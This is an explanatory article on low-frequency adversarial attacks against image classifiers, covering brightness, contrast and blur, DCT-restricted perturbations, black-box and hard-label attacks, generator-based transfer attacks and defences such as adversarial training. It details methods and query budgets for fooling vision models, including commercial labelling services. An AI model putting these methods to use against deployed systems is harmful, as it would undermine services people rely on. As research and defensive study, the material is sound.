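# Low-frequency attacks on image classifiers: brightness, contrast and blur

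## Images, spatial frequencies and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that turns the pixel values of a picture into a label such as "dog" or "school bus". Small changes to these values can change the label, and an attacker can search for changes that make the classifier fail. Most research on such attacks concerns fine noise, which consists of tiny adjustments that vary from pixel to pixel. A low-frequency attack instead uses smooth changes, such as brightening the whole picture, lowering its contrast or adding soft patches of colour. Blur is often included in the same group, though its arithmetic is rather different.

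A photograph of a dog on a lawn can be altered by adding a little random noise to every pixel, lightening every pixel by the same amount, lowering the contrast so that lights and darks move towards grey, or putting it slightly out of focus. A person will still recognise the dog in each version. A classifier's answer is hard to predict for a single photograph, but its average accuracy can be measured. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tested ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on photographs from ImageNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The network labelled 76.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Averaged over five preset strengths of each change, its accuracy was 69.8% for brightness, 50.2% for defocus blur, 44.9% for random (Gaussian) noise and 44.5% for contrast. Changing the brightness therefore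 did modest harm, while changing the contrast, which a viewer might mistake for mist, reduced accuracy about as much as noise did.

Models newer than ResNet-50 have the same problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families, which convert an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other programs to use. Everyday edits, including changes to brightness, contrast and blur, often changed the embeddings substantially. Blur like that of frosted glass cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier built on such embeddings by 9.4%. How bad a change looks is a poor guide to how much it lowers accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, severe noise and compression often had little effect, while upsampling or a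 mild geometric distortion could lower accuracy by up to 34 percentage points.

People make mistakes on altered pictures too. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed 7,718 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to pick one of 16 categories. The pictures had 14 kinds of corruption, including brightness, blur and noise, at every strength from invisible to total. None of the 21 networks tested fully matched human accuracy over that range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, three networks were more accurate than people, but only once more than 85% of the visual information was gone. Earlier, Dodge and Karam (2017) found in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* that people's accuracy drops faster under blur than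 under noise, while the networks of the time showed the opposite pattern. Later networks may have improved more against noise than against blur, but this is a guess, because the two studies used different networks and very different viewing times.

### Adversarial examples

Nobody chose the changes in those tests to defeat a particular network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model mislabel it, though a person would still label it correctly. The perturbation, usually written δ, is the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel.

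The idea of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to a 1988 paper and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial examples by treating the attack as an optimisation problem. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker fixes a set Δ of permitted perturbations and searches it for a δ that makes the classifier's loss on x + δ as large as possible. The loss rises as the classifier's score for y falls.

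What counts as an adversarial example depends on the choice of Δ. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) say it should contain only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. Many papers also require the change to be invisible. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018), for example, counts an attack as successful only if the new image differs imperceptibly from the original. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the formal definition of adversarial examples an ill-posed problem, partly because perceptibility is subjective. Invisibility is also the wrong criterion for changes in light and blur, because a brightened photo of a dog still shows the same dog even if it is visibly brighter than the original.

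How an attacker searches for an adversarial image depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. A black-box attacker can only send in images and read the output, which is sometimes a score for every label and sometimes just the winning label. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image on a substitute model and then uses it on the target. NIST classes transfer attacks as black-box and uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Guo and colleagues estimate that a white-box attack on an ImageNet ResNet can succeed with as few as ten gradients, whereas the black-box attacks of 2018 needed some 10,000 to 100,000 queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528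 numbers, and most ways of changing them don't help the attack, so an attacker without a gradient has to search for ones that do.

Attack success rate and robust accuracy both measure how well an attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which images were attacked. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack turns 60 of those 80 into errors. A paper can report a success rate of 75% if it attacks only the 80 correctly labelled images, or 80% if it attacks all 100, because the second figure includes the 20 images that the classifier already got wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, which is 20% in both cases.

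An image should count towards robust accuracy only if the classifier is right for *every* perturbation in Δ. Nobody can compute this exactly for realistic networks, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more of them. Croce and colleagues warn that a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, often a very cautious one. The ResNet-50 figures above are instead averages over preset strengths. An attacker would choose the worst strength for each photograph, so accuracy against an attacker with the same five settings can only be equal or lower.

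### Spatial frequency and the discrete cosine transform

Spatial frequency is how quickly light and dark alternate across an image. A sky that fades from pale to deep blue is a low frequency; the weave of a jacket is a high one. Any image is a sum of such alternations, from the slowest to the fastest that the pixel grid can hold, and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) computes how much of each it contains. For a row of d pixels $x_0, \dots, x_{d-1}$ the coefficient for frequency j is

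$$V_j = N_j \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} x_i \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\left(i+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)j\right], \qquad N_0=\sqrt{1/d}, \quad N_j=\sqrt{2/d} \text{ for } j \geq 1.$$

To transform a picture, we apply the same formula along the rows and then along the columns, separately for red, green and blue. The factors $N_j$ make the transform preserve length, meaning that the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixel values. The transform is also reversible.

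Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The row gets lighter from left to right, except for a dip at the third pixel. For j = 0 the cosine equals 1 everywhere, so $V_0$ is half the sum of the pixels, which is 1.0. For j = 1 the cosine takes the values 0.924, 0.383, −0.383 and −0.924, which form half a wave. $V_1$ is −0.338, and it is negative because the row gets lighter to the right. $V_2$ is zero. For j = 3 the cosine changes sign at every step, and $V_3$ is −0.293, which reflects the dip. The squares of the coefficients sum to 1.2, as do the squares of the pixels.

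Most of the content of a photograph is in the low frequencies. Guo and colleagues explain that JPEG compression relies on this, because the high frequencies often carry little more than noise. Classifiers can still make use of those high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only one band of frequencies. Accuracy stayed above 30% with only low frequencies left, which made the pictures look like blobs of colour. It could exceed 50% with only high frequencies left, even though a person can make out almost nothing in those pictures. Some of the detail that affects a classifier's output is therefore detail a viewer wouldn't notice was gone.

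### Brightness, contrast and blur compared

The phrase "low-frequency attack" often groups together different changes to an image. The table applies each change separately to the four-pixel row. The blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, using an end pixel's own value in place of the missing neighbour's.

| Row | Pixels | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
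| Original | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.000 | −0.338 | 0 | −0.293 |
| Brightness shift of 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.200 | −0.338 | 0 | −0.293 |
| Contrast halved about the mean | 0.35, 0.55, 0.45, 0.65 | 1.000 | −0.169 | 0 | −0.147 |
| Blur | 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 | 1.000 | −0.288 | 0 | −0.043 |

A brightness shift adds the same number to every pixel. Adding 0.1 here raises $V_0$ by 0.2 and leaves every other coefficient unchanged, because each of the other cosine waves sums to zero over the row. The perturbation is therefore purely zero-frequency, the lowest possible frequency, unless the shift pushes a pixel past the end of the scale. A shift of 0.3 would leave the last pixel at 1.0 instead of 1.1, so the perturbation would no longer be flat. A strong shift wipes out detail in a photograph's bright clouds in the same way.

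A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a chosen reference value by a factor. If the reference is the image's mean, a factor of one half moves every pixel halfway to the average grey, which leaves $V_0$ unchanged and halves all the other coefficients. The perturbation's spectrum is then a scaled copy of the image's own spectrum with the zero-frequency entry removed, so its frequency content depends on the image. On this rather uneven row, 43% of the perturbation's squared length falls on the fastest wave. On natural photographs the perturbation is mostly low-frequency, as Yin and colleagues found when they averaged the spectra of contrast perturbations over a test set of small photographs. If the reference is zero, the same factor of one half also halves $V_0$, so it darkens the picture as well as reducing its contrast.

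The term "low-frequency" is misleading for blur because it fits the blurred image but not the perturbation. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In the table, this nearly erases the fast coefficient $V_3$ but reduces $V_1$ by only about 15%, so the blurred *image* is even more dominated by low frequencies than the original. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes blurred pictures in this sense as carrying most of their information in the low frequencies. The *perturbation*, which is the blurred row minus the original row, is 0.1, −0.15, 0.15, −0.1, and 96% of its squared length lies in $V_3$. It is a high-frequency pattern because it is the negative of the fine detail that blur removes. Yin and colleagues therefore count many kinds of blur among the high-frequency corruptions, relative to the spectrum of natural images.

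An attack that can add only low-frequency waves can therefore change a scene's lighting but cannot defocus it. Classifiers also respond differently to the two changes. Yin and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with a filter in front of it that passed only low frequencies, and another with a filter that passed only high frequencies. Under defocus blur, accuracy was 50.2% for an ordinary network, 58.0% for the low-frequency version and 44.1% for the high-frequency version. Under contrast changes, the figures were 44.5%, 34.7% and 49.1%. Each filter helped against one change and hurt against the other, which suggests that contrast and blur are different kinds of threat.

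### Lp norms and why they fit these changes badly

To compare attacks, researchers need a measure of how much each one changed the image, and the customary measure is an Lp norm of the perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 2, the Lp norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. L0 is an exception to this pattern and counts how many values changed. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the L2 distance can stay small when many pixels each change a little, as in a typical noise attack.

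An attacker has a budget ε, and Δ is the set of all perturbations with norm at most ε. Croce and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. The denominator is 255 because ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, their budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training, usually uses such a budget too.

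Raising the brightness of a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.1 makes it look somewhat lighter, if a viewer notices at all. The change has an L-infinity size of 0.1, or 25.5/255, which is more than six times the ImageNet budget. Its L2 length is 0.1 times the square root of 150,528, or about 38.8. That is nineteen times the length of the noise in a white-box attack by Guo and colleagues, which succeeded on every image with an average squared change of 0.0000278 per pixel value, or a length of about 2. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget of 0.5 allows a uniform shift of at most 0.009, a little over two of the 256 levels, which nobody would see.

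Blur exceeds the L-infinity limit at different pixels, those next to sharp edges. With the weights from the table, a black pixel next to a white area rises by 0.25, or about 64/255, which is sixteen times the ImageNet budget, while the pixels of an even sky do not change. Because the limit applies to every pixel, one sharp edge is enough to put the whole image over it.

A perturbation's length is no better a guide to a classifier's errors. Yin and colleagues added single waves to ImageNet pictures. A wave of length 24 could push accuracy below 10%, and one of length 15.7 below 30%, with the content still clearly visible. At the lowest frequencies, waves of length 15.7 reduced accuracy far less. Each colour channel was perturbed separately, so it may be fairer to compare these lengths with the brightness shift's length in one channel, 22.4.

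The underlying problem is that Lp norms ignore how a perturbation is arranged. Shuffling its entries among the pixels can turn a smooth gradient into noise, yet every Lp norm stays the same. Human vision depends heavily on arrangement. Context also matters. Shen and colleagues point out that the same brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked people to label two sets of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, all at an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from the originals. They steered one set towards the originals as measured by SSIM, a similarity score that compares small windows of two images, and steered the other set away. Participants labelled 91% of the originals correctly, 79% of the first set and 36% of the second. A similar experiment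 with the L2 distance fixed at 6 gave 93%, 89% and 57%. A uniform brightness shift of 0.1 on a picture of that size has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 5.5, so it is as large as the changes in the first experiment and nearly as large as those in the second. Yet such a shift seems very unlikely to stop people from recognising the picture.

Enlarging the budget therefore does not solve the problem. A limit of 4/255 excludes almost every change of lighting that a photographer would notice. A limit of 25.5/255 allows the brightness shift, but it also allows every noise pattern of the same amplitude, including patterns that stop people from recognising the object. An error on such an image is not evidence of a weakness in the classifier. One alternative is to use another similarity measure, such as SSIM or LPIPS, which compares the internal features that a neural network computes from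 two images. The other is to define Δ by the operation itself instead of by a single distance, for example as all uniform shifts up to 0.1, all contrast factors between 0.7 and 1.3, or all blurs up to a certain width.

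## Smooth perturbations built from low frequencies only

An attacker can limit a perturbation's frequencies as well as its size. Guo and colleagues proposed building the perturbation only from low frequencies, which makes it look like soft patches of colour. They aimed to reduce the number of queries needed for black-box attacks, because they suspected that random low-frequency perturbations would fool the classifier more often.

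### Keeping only the lowest coefficients

The DCT turns each colour channel of a d-by-d image into a d-by-d table of coefficients, with the slowest waves in the top-left corner. The attacker chooses a ratio r between 0 and 1, puts numbers into the top-left block of rd by rd entries, sets every other entry to zero and inverts the transform:

$$\delta = \mathrm{IDCT}(V), \qquad V_{j,k} = 0 \text{ unless } j < rd \text{ and } k < rd.$$

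For a 224-by-224 image and r = 1/8, the block is 28 by 28, and the three channels together have 2,352 free values instead of 150,528. The highest-frequency wave in the block alternates between light and dark stripes about eight pixels wide. At r = 1/32, only 147 free values remain, and the narrowest stripes are about 37 pixels wide. The block always contains the zero-frequency coefficient, so the attacker can still brighten or darken the whole picture.

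Guo and colleagues first tried this without any search. They drew random perturbations of a set length from blocks of different sizes and added them to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At equal length, low-frequency noise fooled a ResNet-50 more often than ordinary pixel noise (r = 1) did. Noise with r = 1/8 was the most effective over lengths up to 20 (a typical change of about 0.05 per pixel value). Smaller blocks were less effective, which fits Yin and colleagues' finding that single waves at the lowest frequencies do comparatively little harm.

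A white-box attack needs one extra operation per step. The attacker computes the gradient for every pixel as usual, takes its DCT, erases everything outside the block and uses the rest to update the coefficients. Because the inverse DCT is linear and preserves length, the chain rule gives exactly this recipe. With ℓ for the loss and v for the block of free coefficients,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \left[\mathrm{DCT}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta}\right)\right]_{\text{top-left block}}.$$

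Suppose the gradient for a row of four pixels is 3, −1, 1, −3. An ordinary step would lighten the first pixel a lot, darken the second a little, lighten the third a little and darken the fourth a lot. The gradient's DCT coefficients are 0, 3.38, 0 and 2.93. With r = 1/2, only the first two are kept, and inverting them gives 2.21, 0.91, −0.91, −2.21, a smooth slope from lightening to darkening. The second pixel now gets lighter, which works against the attack but is unavoidable with a smooth slope. To a first approximation, a smooth step raises the loss 76% as much as an unrestricted step of the same length.

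The same drawback appears in the results on ResNet-50. Guo and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The last column gives their mean squared error converted to a Euclidean length.

| Ratio r | Free values | Success rate | Mean squared error | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all frequencies) | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 2.0 |
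| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 3.2 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 4.9 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 4.8 |

With 1/64 of the free values, the attack still fooled the network on every image, using a perturbation about 1.6 times as long as the unrestricted one. The change was still very faint, typically about two of the 256 brightness levels, and would not look like different lighting. The attack began to fail only when the block became very small. In this table, the restriction doesn't help a white-box attacker facing an undefended network, because the unrestricted attack already fooled the network on every image with a smaller perturbation.

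### Attacks that see only the model's answers

The boundary attack works when the model returns only its predicted label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it gradually towards the original photograph. At each step the attacker adds a random pattern, rescales the result so that it is no further from the original than before, and moves it a little closer. If the classifier now gives the correct label, the attacker discards the step and has wasted a query. Guo and colleagues instead drew the random patterns from the low-frequency block. Since the best ratio varies between images, their attack runs several searches at ratios from 1/4 to 1/32 and drops the less successful half every 500 steps.

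The test used 1,000 photographs that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. An attack counted as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, a perturbation length of about 12.3. Among successful runs, the original attack used a median of 4,020 queries and the low-frequency version 1,128. Part of this saving arises because the low-frequency version fixes the size of its noise and uses one query per step, while the original uses two. Counted in steps, the medians are about 2,010 and 1,128, a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.6. The gap in queries was wider for fainter perturbations. To reach an average length of about 7, the original needed 14,217 queries on average and the low-frequency version 2,926.

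When the model also returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient. The NES attack (short for natural evolution strategies) adds m random patterns η to the current image z, one at a time, and averages them, weighting each pattern by the loss it produces:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(z+\eta_i)\,\eta_i,$$

where σ sets the strength of the patterns. If every pattern is smooth, the estimated gradient is smooth too. In this test the attacker had to make ResNet-50 output one particular wrong label, chosen at random, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.03. Drawing the patterns from low frequencies cut the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444 and raised the success rate within 100,000 queries from 94.7% to 98.6%. However, the ratio was 1/2, which keeps a quarter of all coefficients and allows stripes only two pixels wide. The result is evidence for leaving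 out the very finest detail, and says little about soft patches.

Guo and other colleagues followed this work in 2019 with SimBA-DCT, a simpler attack that changes one DCT wave at a time and keeps the changes that help. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) lists both SimBA-DCT's published ImageNet result, 97.8% success with an average of 1,283 queries, and a re-run that reached 86.9% with about 2,112 queries. Query counts evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

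### Better directions, or just fewer of them

Guo and colleagues attribute their results to classifiers learning to rely on low frequencies. These frequencies hold most of a photograph's content, so a network trained on photographs should respond strongly to them, and an attack on them disturbs what the network relies on. A simpler explanation is that 2,352 numbers are easier to search than 150,528.

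The simpler explanation cannot account for the random-noise test. If the noise were confined to 2,352 directions picked at random from the whole space, it would on average fool the network exactly as often as pixel noise does, because a random vector from a randomly chosen subspace has the same distribution as a random vector from the full space. Using fewer directions therefore helps only if the classifier is more sensitive to them than to the ones left out.

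We can roughly estimate from the white-box table how much more the low-frequency directions matter. Restricting the attack to the block at r = 1/8 requires 2.5 times the squared length. If the classifier were linear near each image, this would mean that the block holds about 40% of the gradient's squared length in 1.6% of the directions. Random noise from the block would then line up with the gradient about five times as well as pixel noise. Networks are not linear, and the same calculation wrongly predicts that r = 1/16 should work even better for random noise, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at most. Guo and colleagues also cite Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), who found that restricting an attack to high frequencies does not bring the same benefit.

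More recent evidence comes from a method that does not use frequency. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, point out that the gradient of a network with 1,000 classes is always a combination of at most 1,000 patterns, so nearly all of an image's 150,528 directions are useless to first order. Finding the useful ones is difficult without access to the model. They computed gradients on 9,000 images with a different network, DenseNet-121, and tried to extract a small set of directions from those gradients. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, reduced the search to 9,024 directions, and the attack then did about as well as with no reduction. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, did much better.

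With the autoencoder's directions, a label-only attack on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species needed perturbations with a median length of 0.82 instead of 2.64. On ImageNet, the median fell from 1.63 to 1.07 for a vision transformer, which relates patches of a picture to one another, and from 2.05 to 1.40 for EfficientNet, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Liu, Shi and colleagues used 100 images for each comparison. The linear method's failure is good evidence that using fewer directions does little unless they are the right ones.

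So the low-frequency directions are better than average against ResNet-50. It is less certain that this is because the network uses low frequencies to recognise objects. Yin and colleagues showed with filtered pictures that classifiers can also use high frequencies, so they don't depend only on the low-frequency content that Guo and colleagues had in mind. A network could also be sensitive to a smooth patch of colour that it never uses to identify anything.

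### Perlin noise and a misleading name

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) produces smooth patterns with Perlin noise instead of the DCT. Perlin noise is a computer graphics technique for making natural-looking textures such as clouds. It assigns random slopes to the points of a coarse grid and interpolates smoothly between them. Unlike the DCT block, it has no sharp cut-off frequency, but Brunner and colleagues expected the two kinds of pattern to be very similar in practice.

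Researchers added Perlin noise to the boundary attack and tried to make Inception-v3, a convolutional network, assign a randomly chosen wrong label to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. An attack succeeded if the perturbation's length fell below 25.89 within 15,000 queries. The success rate was 33% with ordinary noise and 57% with Perlin noise. Adding a mask, which concentrates the changes where the current image still differs most from the original, raised it to 80%, and also using gradients from a second network raised it to 85%. Of these additions, Perlin noise had the largest effect on its own.

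Brunner and colleagues also tried random guessing in a 2018 competition, where attacks were run against the five strongest defended models entered. Each attack had 1,000 queries per 64-by-64 picture and could aim for any wrong label. The median length of the perturbations found was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. Random guessing doesn't benefit from a smaller search space as such, so this extends Guo and colleagues' random-noise result to models other than ResNet-50, including ones built to resist attack.

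Later researchers trained a network to produce the perturbation, as in *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023). The perturbation is not purely low-frequency, although the name stands for "Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack". The attack first blurs the photograph. A generator network takes the original photograph and a target label and produces a pattern, which is added to the blurred copy. The attack then limits every pixel value to within 16/255 of the original. Blurring removes the photograph's own fine texture to make room for that of the target class, which the pattern supplies. Both the removed and the added texture are high-frequency parts of the perturbation.

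The idea came from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues replaced the fine detail of 1,000 pictures with that of a photograph of a bull mastiff. Five networks mislabelled between 21% and 42% of the results, but none labelled more than 6.1% of them "bull mastiff". A generator trained against ResNet-50 for four target labels worked far better. DenseNet-121 gave the target label for 80.1% of the generator's images, VGG-19 for 66.6% and Inception-ResNet-v2 for 15.2%. C-GSP, an earlier generator of the same design without the blur, reached 55.2%, 36.2% and 11.5%. With 100 possible target labels and a generator trained against DenseNet-121, Wang and colleagues reached between 9.2% and 39.8% on five other networks. These results are impressive for a targeted transfer attack, but they are evidence about texture and do not show that smooth perturbations transfer well.

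### Hard-label attacks in 2026

More recent attacks have replaced these methods but still use their central idea. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack for the hard-label setting, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. DPAttack mainly changes the starting point. Earlier attacks often began with random noise and used many queries to improve it, while DPAttack takes its first pattern from the statistics of the photograph under attack.

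The attacker cuts the picture into small blocks, such as 8 by 8 pixels, and takes the DCT of each. For every frequency, the attacker measures how much the coefficient varies from block to block and draws random noise that varies by the same amount. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so this noise does too. The attacker then inverts the transform and keeps only the sign at each pixel, so the pattern raises or lowers every value by the same amount. This step gives the smooth patches hard edges, which contain high frequencies, so the finished pattern is only roughly low-frequency. Generating it takes no queries. The attack then flips the signs of whole runs of neighbouring values, large groups before small ones, and keeps the flips that let it succeed with a smaller change. It also tries a second starting pattern, made of coloured squares in the low-frequency part of the image, and uses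 whichever pattern succeeds with the smaller change.

The starting pattern needed an average change of only 0.078 per pixel value to cause an error on ResNet-50, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. Two older attacks, RayS and ADBA, start with a plain brightness shift, which moves every pixel in the same direction. Their starting points needed average changes of 0.518 and 0.354. A uniform shift, the lowest frequency, is therefore a poor starting point, and the advantage comes from patches that vary across the picture.

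Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to networks being most sensitive at the frequencies where photographs vary most. Their measurements support this explanation unevenly. For a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 in the brightness channel and higher in the two colour channels. For ResNet-50 it was above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness. For an adversarially trained network it was 0.70 in brightness and negative in both colour channels.

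The table gives success rates when no pixel value may change by more than 0.05, about three times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used 200 images per test. ADBA is the strongest older attack in most of their comparisons. The CLIP model classified pictures from ObjectNet, a collection of photos of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Model | Queries allowed | DPAttack | ADBA |
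|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 55.0% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-H-14) | 50 | 39.5% | 7.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-H-14) | 1,000 | 78.5% | 61.0% |

The better starting pattern helps most when queries are limited. On ResNet-50, both attacks succeeded on nearly every image once they had 3,000 queries. A separate test on a vision transformer changed only the starting pattern. With 500 queries, the attack succeeded 70.5% of the time when it started from Gaussian noise and 85.5% when it started from the frequency-based pattern. The advantage was smaller on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, where DPAttack reached 48.5% in 1,000 queries and ADBA reached 45.0%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's. DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with a median of 21 to 23 queries, while ADBA succeeded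 on 33% to 83%.

### Attacks through an image generator

The attacks so far use a formula to impose low frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) obtains them as a by-product of an image generator. Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text, includes an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into a picture. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the latent has 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. A small change to the latent usually decodes to a smooth change in the picture.

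The attacker encodes the photograph into a latent representation and adjusts this latent over 150 steps to raise the loss of a substitute classifier. At each step, the attacker decodes the latent, resizes and crops the picture in four random ways, and averages the loss over the four versions, so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact size or position. A penalty discourages changes of more than 16/255 to any pixel value. Every tenth step, the attacker slightly blurs the accumulated change to the latent. On average over 100 images, the perturbations had energy more concentrated in low frequencies than those of any rival attack that Shaar and colleagues tested.

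They prepared 1,000 ImageNet pictures on each of three convolutional networks and tested them on nine networks, five convolutional and four transformer-based. Their published averages include the network used to prepare the images, where success is close to certain. The averages below exclude that network, and "best rival" means whichever of seven other attacks did best in that column.

| Prepared on | Latent attack, other eight networks | Best rival | Latent attack, ViT-B/16 only | Best rival |
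|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 82.2% | 71.3% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 91.5% | 89.4% | 81.7% | 66.6% |
| VGG-16 | 98.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 38.8% |

The gain is largest on transformers such as ViT-B/16. Some other attacks did better on convolutional networks. For example, when the images were prepared on ResNet-50, an attack called P2FA fooled VGG-16 with 98.2% of them, compared with 92.8% for the latent attack. All nine targets are ImageNet classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the attack transfers to the large vision models of 2026.

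The comparison may also favour the latent attack because its limit of 16/255 is only a penalty, so the changes it makes can exceed it. Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of squared error) of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 per pixel value, more than the nominal maximum. Encoding and decoding a picture without attacking it produces a typical change of about 13/255, and the networks mislabelled 10.2% of such pictures. In a small user study, most viewers could tell that the attacked images had been modified.

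It is also unclear whether low frequencies make these images transfer. When Shaar and colleagues added the blurring step to a basic version of the attack, average success fell from 96.8% to 82.0%. This suggests that smoothness isn't the whole explanation, but the blurring also made the perturbation smaller, which would weaken any attack. *IDATA* (2026) applies the restriction more directly, by splitting a latent into low- and high-frequency parts and changing only the low-frequency part. It does this with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from detail much as the DCT does. The paper argues that changes to the high-frequency part use up the budget on details that don't carry over to other networks.

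*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about CLIP. Filtering the middle and high frequencies out of adversarial images abruptly changed CLIP's embeddings of them, which suggests that the attacks depended on these frequencies. Attacks confined to low frequencies were inefficient. This is compatible with DPAttack's success on CLIP. An attacker who has the gradient can find the most damaging fine pattern directly, and needs a larger perturbation if it has to be smooth, as in Guo and colleagues' white-box test. Without the gradient, an attacker is very unlikely to find that fine pattern by chance and does better by guessing smooth ones.

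## Why smooth perturbations weaken defences built against noise

Most of the networks attacked so far had no defence. The owner of a classifier can make an attack harder by training the network on pictures altered by an attack, or by cleaning each picture before classifying it. On ImageNet, both methods have worked much better against fine noise than against smooth patterns, and researchers disagree about why.

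### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network in its current state, then adjusts its parameters θ so that it labels the attacked pictures correctly, and repeats this for every batch of pictures. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, write it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

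In adversarial training, the inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on its results. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an L-infinity limit, each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then trims any change larger than ε. Chen and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255, so every update of the network needed about ten extra gradient computations. The method also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, where Yin and colleagues measured 87.3% for an adversarially trained network and 96.3% for an ordinary one.

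The adversarial training objective allows any perturbation within ε, whether smooth or noisy. But the inner search returns only one perturbation per picture, so the network trains mostly against the kind the search tends to find. If that is nearly always fine noise, the network may learn little about smooth perturbations of the same size.

### Cleaning the picture first

A cleaning step is meant to remove the perturbation and keep the image content. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes a single odd pixel. JPEG compression stores the high-frequency DCT coefficients coarsely or drops them. A trained denoiser is a second network that learns to undo attacks.

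All three defences work best when the perturbation is finer than the image content. If the perturbation alternates between +0.06 and −0.06 from one pixel to the next, the blur used earlier, with weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, cancels it completely. If the perturbation is instead a slope that rises steadily to 0.06 across the picture, the same blur leaves it unchanged except at the edges.

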